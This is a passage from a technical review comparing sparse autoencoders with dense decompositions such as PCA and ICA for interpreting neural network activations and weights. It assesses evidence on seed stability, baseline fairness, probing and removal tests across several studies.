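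The benchmark reproduces patterns known from language models, which is one reason to take it seriously. Matryoshka SAEs do well on it despite mediocre reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAE components. The designers knew of these patterns beforehand, so predicting a new one would be a better test.

### Do the same components come back?

The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers can instead compare the components found in two training runs. If an SAE finds the network's own features, another SAE trained on the same data should find most of them too.

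*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, based on two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) then tested larger TopK SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They paired the components one to one, once by reading vectors and once by writing vectors. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

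By this definition, two SAEs with about 33,000 components trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of them. Two with 131,000 components trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's components appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active components per token lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs trained with the original sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which may explain the earlier results.

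Components that appeared in more runs had higher automated interpretability scores on average, but many unshared components were also interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the component's cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Each run therefore misses some interpretable components that another run would find.

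Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They use MCC to compare two learned dictionaries with each other, rather than one dictionary with the ground truth, and report about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42 percent is a share above a cut-off, so the two results differ less than they seem to. If three quarters of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.30, the average would be 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also required the reading vectors to agree, and the two papers used different SAEs.

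To support using agreement between runs as a proxy for how well SAEs recover the true features, Song and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs matched the true features with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs, and agreement between runs followed the same pattern. However, a random direction in eight dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.68 with the nearest of 16 features. One-to-one matching would lower that somewhat, so 0.63 may be little better than chance.

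On language models, the ranking of the two designs is reversed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs of each design on GPT-2 from different seeds and measured how often each component had a close match in the other runs, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7 between writing vectors. In a TopK SAE with 64 active components, 52 percent of components reappeared in nearly every run and 10 percent in almost none. In an SAE with the original penalty and similar sparsity, the figures were 81 and 0.3 percent, but it explained only 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for the TopK SAE. The synthetic results give little reason to expect the older design to be more accurate on real activations. If it isn't, high agreement between runs is not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the true features.

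A component that reappears in few training runs isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable components of different SAEs occupied largely the same region of activation space, and that this region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable components occupied. The runs seem to recover the same region but divide it differently, much as PCA can return any pair of axes when two variances are equal. In a synthetic test, features confined to a shared plane reappeared in about a quarter of runs, while other features nearly always reappeared. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable component.

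In one test, agreement between seeds distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which average automated interpretability scores have not done reliably. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable components fell sharply, although the SAEs could still get high detection scores. Researchers who run several seeds to estimate their error can therefore use agreement between seeds as a second check on the same SAEs, with almost no extra work.

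## Comparisons of sparse and dense decompositions

Two runs of the same SAE design are easy to compare because their dictionaries have the same size, a similar L0 and the same kind of scores. Principal components, independent components and neurons differ from SAE components in all three respects, so researchers have to decide what to hold equal before they can say which method gives more interpretable components.

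### Share, number and what to hold equal

A larger share of PCA components than SAE components can pass an interpretability test even when the SAE has more passing components in total. Suppose 30 percent of 768 principal components pass, or about 230, and 20 percent of an SAE's 24,576 components pass, or about 4,900. Which result matters depends on the use. Someone who inspects components at random will find a good one sooner with PCA, after about three tries instead of five. For cataloguing what a layer represents, the SAE is far more useful, unless many of its components are near-duplicates. To explain a single token with an SAE whose L0 is 50, a reader has 50 components to examine, and about ten of them pass if common and rare components pass equally often. With PCA, all 768 components have a score on that token, and about 540 of them fail the test.

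Researchers can remove some of the differences by matching the two methods, but each kind of match gives something up.

| Held equal | How to do it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Train an SAE with only 768 components | The large dictionary that is the main reason for using an SAE |
| Active components per token | Keep only the 50 largest principal scores on each token | The exact reconstruction that full PCA offers |
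| Reconstruction error | Drop low-variance principal components until PCA's error equals the SAE's | Any meaning in the dropped components |
| Fitting cost | Give both methods the same data and computing time | Whatever the slower method could reach with more |

Training an SAE can take far more data than fitting ICA. Liu and Han report that each SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection used between 4 and 16 billion training tokens, while their own ICA fits used one million activations per layer.

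Sparse and dense methods should be compared using the same activations, test texts, judge and rule for sampling components, with each signed component split into its positive and negative ends. The baseline should also be tuned as much as the new method. Researchers can easily search dozens of settings for the new method but run the baseline once with the software's default settings. Publishing a diagnostic for each method guards against this, such as the share of ICA components that converged, or the SAE's explained variance and number of dead components.

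### Early results on language models

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE components with neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components in the residual stream. They scored 150 components per method by having a language model describe each one and predict its activations. Their SAEs had only twice as many components as the stream has dimensions, so the comparison does not depend on a very large dictionary.

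In the early layers, the SAE components scored far higher than all four alternatives, but the lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE offered almost no improvement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that later components are harder for a language model to describe because they are more complex and often best understood through their effect on the output.

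The comparison may underestimate ICA. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to about 4 million activations, while PCA received as much data as the SAEs. Liu and Han add that the code used standard, unoptimised software, the kind that failed on most layers in their own trial with GPT-2 Small. Poor convergence would lower ICA's score, so a better-fitted ICA would probably have done at least as well as the tie in layer 4.

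The scoring may also have helped the SAE, because the correlation is higher when a judge can tell a component's top texts from random ones. An SAE component is zero on most random texts, so a judge who predicts zero for them is usually right. A principal component also varies across random texts, and a description of its strongest examples won't predict that variation.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran an intervention that compared SAEs with PCA. They used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the model should complete the sentence with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. The test has four steps:

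1. Run the model on a version of the sentence in which that other person has a different name, and record every component's score at each token.
2. Run the model on the original sentence. For each selected component, add its direction to the activation, multiplied by the difference between the recorded score and the present one.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions still are from those for the changed sentence, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
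4. Add further components in an order chosen by a search algorithm on 50 such examples.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, on the single task tested, reaching a given KL divergence took fewer and smaller changes to SAE components than to principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which is good evidence that the advantage came from sparsity and not from dictionary training in general. But the sparser dictionaries could not bring the divergence as low, because editing their components leaves unchanged whatever part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing all the principal components would reproduce the target exactly. The SAE is therefore better when a few changes are enough, and PCA is better when the edit must be nearly complete.

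*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), which tested a one-layer transformer, is the other early result that later papers usually cite. Liu and Han list it and Cunningham and colleagues' paper among the studies that found SAE components more interpretable than neurons or classical decompositions.

### An image model where clustering did better

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) obtained a different ranking in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They studied an early layer of a ResNet50 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a component most strongly. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in another image classifier.

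K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, scored best. It groups the activation vectors into *K* clusters by direction and uses the centre of each cluster as a component. These components had a mean index of −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best SAE (higher is better, and the units are arbitrary). They also scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons and the components from PCA, ICA and NMF. Changing *K* from 128 to 512 made little difference.

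O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) point out in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that k-means is equivalent to sparse coding with a single active component per input. This makes it the sparsest method in the comparison, so the result does not favor dense methods.

The index also favors k-means, much as kurtosis favors ICA, because grouping images by their activations tends to put similar images together. It uses only five images per component, so it can't detect false positives at moderate scores or relevant images that the component misses.

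Klindt and colleagues made a harder comparison with neurons by replacing human participants in the two-image test with an automatic judge and choosing test images that activated the component less strongly. The k-means components remained more predictable than neurons at every difficulty. Their advantage was largest when the judge compared average colour and smaller when it compared object categories, so the images that activate many of these components may share colours more than objects.

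The automatic judge agreed reasonably well with people in the early layers of a ResNet50, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but less well in later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore used an early layer, and their ranking may not hold deeper in the network.

They also split the layer's neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, then ran k-means on each separately, and the resulting components scored about equally well. This suggests that a group of neurons that are hard to interpret individually can contain as much interpretable structure as a group that are easy to interpret.

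### Directions and encoders

An SAE consists of a dictionary of writing vectors and an encoder that selects which vectors to use on each input. A poor score can come from either part, and O'Neill and colleagues separate the effects of the two.

O'Neill and colleagues consider *N* features, of which at most *K* are active at once, represented in *M* dimensions, where *M* is smaller than *N*. According to the theory of compressed sensing, a good enough algorithm can work out which features are active if *M* is at least about *K* log(*N*/*K*). They prove that an ordinary SAE encoder cannot do so for every possible input when *K* is 2 or more. The encoder computes each component's score from one weighted sum of the *M* activations, followed by a simple nonlinear function. Before that function, the *N* scores can vary in only *M* independent ways, too few to match all the combinations of active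 features. The gap between the encoder's scores and the best possible ones is called the amortisation gap. The proof establishes that the gap exists but not how large it is in a language model.

O'Neill and colleagues tested alternatives to the SAE encoder, including an encoder with extra layers and a procedure that keeps the SAE's dictionary but searches for the best scores separately on each input. On synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time, encoders with extra layers predicted the true scores better than the SAE encoder once they had enough computing power. O'Neill and colleagues report that more powerful encoders also gave more interpretable components on GPT-2 activations.

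Projecting onto PCA's directions gives their exact scores, but an SAE's encoder can give inaccurate ones. When PCA beats an SAE on a test of when components fire, the SAE's directions may still be good, with the encoder activating them at the wrong times. Researchers could compare the directions themselves by computing both dictionaries' scores with the same search procedure.

### Components for stored facts

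*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) later tested the methods on factual knowledge. It compared SAEs from Gemma Scope with PCA, ICA and random directions on the activations inside the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers gave the models sentences to complete, such as "Heaton Park is located in", and studied the components that were most active during completion.

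The interpretability score is a small version of the prediction test. GPT-4o-mini reads the three samples that activate a component most, then predicts the component's activation on six others, three with high activation and three chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On the 9B model, the SAE components averaged about 0.64, roughly twice the score of ICA, the best alternative. A correlation over six unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so scores for single components are very noisy, although averages over many components can still be precise.

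Chen and colleagues then compared SAE components with neurons selected by a method for locating stored facts. SAE components from the residual stream after the feed-forward block averaged about 0.6, four times the neurons' average. Averaging could put neurons at a disadvantage, since one fact often activates 20 or more of them but far fewer SAE components. The researchers therefore also ranked the units by activation and scored them one at a time. The most active SAE components scored about 0.7, while the most active neurons scored below 0.4.

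This is good evidence that, on factual sentences, strongly active SAE components are easier to predict than strongly active neurons. It provides little evidence about the rest of either set, because the selection rule kept only components whose activation exceeded 30 percent of the highest activation. For PCA and ICA, the same rule keeps only positive scores, so the comparison excludes the negative end of each component.

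The ranking of ICA is less certain, because the paper's description of its baselines can't be entirely right. It reports four times as many ICA components as the activations have dimensions, but the standard algorithm it names can't return more components than dimensions. It also reports four times as many random directions as dimensions and describes them as mutually perpendicular, which is impossible. The SAE settings it lists are for a different design from the Gemma Scope SAEs named in the main text. These may be errors in the description, but they make it unclear what the ICA score measures.

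The paper's removal test also counts damage from imperfect reconstruction as an effect of removing SAE components. To remove components, Chen and colleagues set the scores of those components to zero, rebuild the activation from the rest and put it back into the model. To remove a neuron, they set it to zero, which involves no reconstruction. They then measure the share of the correct answer's probability that is lost. Removing a single residual-stream component reduced the probability by about 60 percent, three times as much as removing a neuron. Subtracting the loss from reconstruction with nothing removed would show how much of that effect comes from the component. Cunningham and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only the change in each score to the original activation.

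Chen and colleagues present another result as direct evidence that SAE components are monosemantic. They chose components associated with five relations, such as a person's employer, and varied the proportion of test facts that involved those relations. The SAE components were almost inactive at zero percent and became more active as the proportion rose, while the neurons were already active at zero percent and changed less. Some of this difference comes from the SAE's threshold, which sets weak responses to zero, much as subtracting a constant raised CCMAS in the earlier example. A fairer test would apply a threshold to the neurons that gives them the same firing rate as the SAE components.

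SAEs have done less well in tests of causal roles. They scored above principal components but below neurons on *RAVEL*, and no better than neurons on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

### ICA with a better fit

*ICA Lens* is the most thorough attempt to test a dense method fairly on language models. Liu and Han divide each activation vector by its length so that a few very long vectors cannot dominate the fit. If a layer still fails the 95 percent convergence rule, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Halving lets the method return components for difficult layers, but the smaller set no longer spans the whole activation space, so edits rely on an approximate reconstruction.

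The interpretability test used 50 converged components drawn at random from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. An expert annotator labelled the end of each component with the strongest score. The annotator examined the top examples, and weaker ones where the pattern was ambiguous, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. For example, a component labelled "Gaming language" scored 21.5 and ranked first on a sentence about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but scored 0.2 and ranked 634th on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner.

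Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label and 127 (85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 90) received a high-confidence one. About two thirds of the labels concerned particular words, short phrases or surface form, and the rest described sentences, topics, text position or more distant context.

A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels. The results supported 121 of them and partly supported the other six. This expert often narrowed the labels, for example from "Scientific research, Citation" to the full stop that ends the title in a scientific reference.

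These figures are more convincing than a gallery of examples because Liu and Han chose the components at random, counted the failures and tested each label on sentences that could have contradicted it. But they don't show that ICA is better than another method. The audit included no SAE components or random directions, and the annotators knew what they were labelling. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most random directions too, so a high rate of labels may partly reflect how readily people find patterns. The test sentences make that less likely here, but measuring the effect would require annotators to label random directions as well.

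The results also depend on which components were labelled. Liu and Han sampled only converged components and labelled one end of each. The other 150 ends may be harder to interpret. The second audit left out the 23 components whose first labels were below high confidence, so it tested whether high-confidence labels hold up but could not find good labels that the first annotator had missed.

### Probing and removal with ICA components

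Liu and Han next ran two SAEBench tests, splitting every ICA and principal component into its two ends. In sparse probing, ICA came close to the public SAEs on all three models and consistently scored above PCA. It also beat ITDA, a method that builds a sparse dictionary with little training. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA scored above a Matryoshka SAE restricted to its smaller nested dictionaries, which are closer to ICA in size than the full SAE.

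ICA's result against SAEs is impressive given how few components it has. On Gemma 2 2B, ICA can have at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 if the two ends of each are counted separately, while one of the public SAEs has about 16,000. A larger dictionary has more chances of matching a labelled concept by luck, so size should have favoured the SAE.

ICA's lead over PCA is harder to interpret. Liu and Han conclude that departure from a bell curve is a better guide to useful components than variance. But SAEBench's selection step favours high-variance components, which puts many principal components at a disadvantage. Independent components avoid this problem because whitening gives them all the same variance. Rescaling the principal scores to equal variance before selection would show how much of ICA's lead comes from its directions. PCA is not always so weak, since the Local Interaction Basis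 gave no substantial improvement over it on language models.

Neither comparison includes repeated SAE training runs. Chanin found that the training seed accounted for most of the variation in one-component probing scores between similar SAEs, so the result "close to the public SAEs" is better evidence about these particular SAEs than about the method.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the components most relevant to a class. ICA beat the public SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or moderate number of components, but the SAEs caught up and sometimes overtook it as they removed more. Liu and Han attribute this to ICA's smaller size. Five hundred components make up 11 percent of the 4,608 ICA ends but only 3 percent of a 16,000-component SAE, so removing that many from ICA is bound to affect other classes as well.

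The TPP result is the weakest part of the case for ICA. Chanin compared TPP with known true features and found no relation when ten components were removed and a moderate one when 500 were. ICA's advantage therefore appears where TPP is least reliable and shrinks where TPP is somewhat more reliable. Chanin tested only SAEs on synthetic data, so TPP might behave differently with ICA. Liu and Han cite Chanin's audit and treat TPP as a diagnostic that supplements their other results. Their finding supports the claim that removing a few ICA components can strongly affect a probe for one class, but not that ICA separates concepts better than an SAE.

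### How far ICA and SAEs agree

If two methods with different objectives find the same component, it is less likely to be an artefact of either. For each independent component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE writing vector with the most similar direction in the same layer. Most had a moderate match. They also listed the lowest, middle and highest match among the audited components from each model:

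| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The best match among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09. For 30,000 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, it is about 0.15. The lowest matches are therefore no better than chance, while the middle ones are far above it. But a match with a cosine similarity of 0.44 captures only about 19% of the direction's squared length.

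Similar directions often responded to the same text. The middle example from GPT-2 Small is an independent component for the word "after", and its nearest SAE component was the most active in the SAE on the same token. In the lowest matches from GPT-2 Small and Gemma, the nearest SAE component was inactive on the independent component's top example. This check uses only one example per component, so it doesn't show how often the two fire together.

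The methods also differ in how long their components stay active within a sentence. In a sentence about a woman who goes to the bank to deposit a check and withdraw cash, the strongest SAE components tended to peak at one token, while several independent components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Tests that label single tokens may therefore suit SAE components better, and tests on whole texts could suit components that follow a topic, so comparisons should include both.

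An unmatched independent component may be something that the SAE missed, or a mixture of several things that the SAE has separated. Checking whether a few SAE components together reproduce its scores would distinguish these cases. Liu and Han recommend ICA, which takes little compute, as a first look at a layer before training a large dictionary. These results support that use better than they would support replacing SAEs with ICA.

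### One axis or two components

A particle physics study shows how the treatment of signs can change the result of a comparison between sparse and dense decompositions. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) examines a network trained on data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The paper's labels come from physical measurements, such as the total light in an event and the share of "auxiliary" pulses, which are more likely to be noise.

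The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 components on the network's 256-number summary of each event. They accepted a component as a detector only if it separated two kinds of events in new data, both before and after they matched the events on brightness, pulse count and direction. Most components did not meet this standard. One that responds to bright, clean events had an AUROC of 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. Another that responds to events dominated by auxiliary pulses had an AUROC of 0.84 before matching and 0.85 after.

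PCA found the same structure in its tenth component, but with clean and auxiliary-dominated events at opposite ends of a single axis. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues present the SAE's use of separate components as a difference between the methods, but splitting the principal component into its positive and negative ends would also have given one detector for each kind of event. Their main comparison doesn't include the AUROCs of those two ends, so it doesn't show that the SAE's detectors are cleaner.

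Repeating the training with four random seeds weakens the contrast further. A component like the bright-clean one appeared in all four SAEs and passed the full set of checks in three. The component for auxiliary-dominated events passed in only one SAE. These results support the shared axis well, but whether it splits into two validated components depends on the run.

The readable components also mattered little to the network's main task, estimating the neutrino's direction. Removing the bright-clean component increased the angular error by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for unrelated components that fired equally often. Removing another component, which was active on most events and failed the selectivity checks, increased the error by 11 to 15 degrees. A comparison restricted to clearly labeled components would have excluded this one, which had the largest effect. When the researchers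 trained a second output to predict the size of the error, that output depended on the bright-clean component, so the component's importance varies with the task.

### Weight components and the limit of rank

For weights, the dense baseline is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as

*W* = Σ *σ_i u_i v_i*ᵀ

where *v_i* is a reading vector, *u_i* is a writing vector and *σ_i* is the strength of their connection. The number of nonzero *σ_i* equals the rank of the matrix, which can't exceed its smaller dimension. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has at most 768 such components. Any further singular vectors have a strength of zero and contribute nothing to what the matrix computes. If a network stores more than 768 separate operations in that matrix, the SVD cannot give each its own component.

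Sparse methods avoid the limit by switching components on and off. Cao and colleagues write the output for an input *x* as

*ŷ* = Σ *g_c*(*v_c*ᵀ*x*)*u_c*

where the gate *g_c* is 1 if component *c* is active on that token and 0 otherwise. If every gate were always open, the sum would collapse into one fixed matrix, and having more components than its rank would add nothing. Because the gates change, each token gets its own small selection. For a matrix of this size in GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues use 24,576 components, 32 times the maximum rank, with about 32 active per token.

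Braun and colleagues train components to add up to the original weights, while Cao and colleagues require only that the components reproduce the matrix's output on real activations. Cao and colleagues' components could therefore describe the matrix's behaviour well without adding up to its weights.

The title of a 2022 LessWrong forum post co-written by Sid Black describes the singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices as "highly interpretable", a widely cited claim for the dense approach. Cao and colleagues cite the post when listing early methods that they consider limited in interpretability, but their experiments compare only sparse decompositions and so do not test that judgement.

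The table gives the paper's results for one matrix in each of three models. VPD is the earlier method, and the row below it adds the paper's training signal. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to imitate a layer's computation, and is reinterpreted in the paper as a weight decomposition. Each cell shows the intruder score (guessing gives 0.20), then the average overlap between components.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
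|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.03 | 0.57 / 0.03 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| VPD with added signal | 0.43 / 0.00 | 0.25 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.24 |

The intruder scores come from 200 components per method and have margins of error of up to 0.04. The new method clearly beats VPD on all three language models. It also clearly beats the transcoder on GPT-2 and Gemma, but on Qwen the transcoder scores slightly higher, by less than the margin of error. The scores are not a fair way to rank the language models, because the matrices come from different layers and have different functions.

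VPD's creators demonstrated it on a four-layer model, so its near-chance scores on the larger models could reflect poor tuning, as ICA's early results may have. Cao and colleagues partly checked this by ignoring VPD's weakest activations, but its scores on the large models stayed near chance. The margins of error cover only the choice of components, and including variation between training runs could widen them.

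An editing test gave similar but less uniform results. Cao and colleagues deleted the components that most affected one chosen feature of the output and measured how specific the change was. They divided this by the specificity of deleting the same number of random components, so a score of 1 means no advantage over random deletion. On Qwen, their method scored 6.7, the transcoder 2.5 and VPD 0.9. On Gemma, the transcoder scored 4.3 and their method 2.7, so high intruder scores did not guarantee the most specific edits.

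### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the claims that each comparison of decompositions can support. "Runs" refers to repeated fits of the same method, which are necessary for any claim about methods in general.

| Study | Methods | Components tested | Metric | Control or baseline | Runs | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | SAE, neurons, PCA, ICA, random directions | 150 per method | Prediction from a description | Random directions | No repeats shown | SAE components are more predictable in early layers, with no clear lead over ICA in layer 4 |
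| Klindt and colleagues | k-means, SAE, neurons, PCA, ICA, NMF | 256 neurons, 128 to 512 clusters | Similarity of the top five images | Neurons | No repeats shown | Clusters have more uniform top images in one early layer |
| Chen and colleagues | SAE, neurons, PCA, ICA, random directions | Those most active on factual sentences | Prediction on six samples | Random directions | Public SAEs, no repeats shown | Active SAE components are more predictable than active neurons |
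| Liu and Han, audit | ICA | 150 | Labels tested with new sentences | None | One fit per layer | Most converged ICA components have a label that passes simple tests |
| Liu and Han, probing | ICA, SAE, PCA, ITDA | The best few for each concept | Classification accuracy | PCA | One fit per layer | ICA concentrates labelled information about as well as the public SAEs tested |
| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | SAE, PCA, linear probes | 1,024 SAE components | AUROC on matched events | Components with similar firing rates | Four SAE seeds | Both methods find the same axis, and its division into two SAE components is less stable |
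| Cao and colleagues | Four sparse weight decompositions | 200 per method | Intruder test | Guessing | No repeats shown | The new method beats VPD on three matrices, with no evidence about singular vectors |
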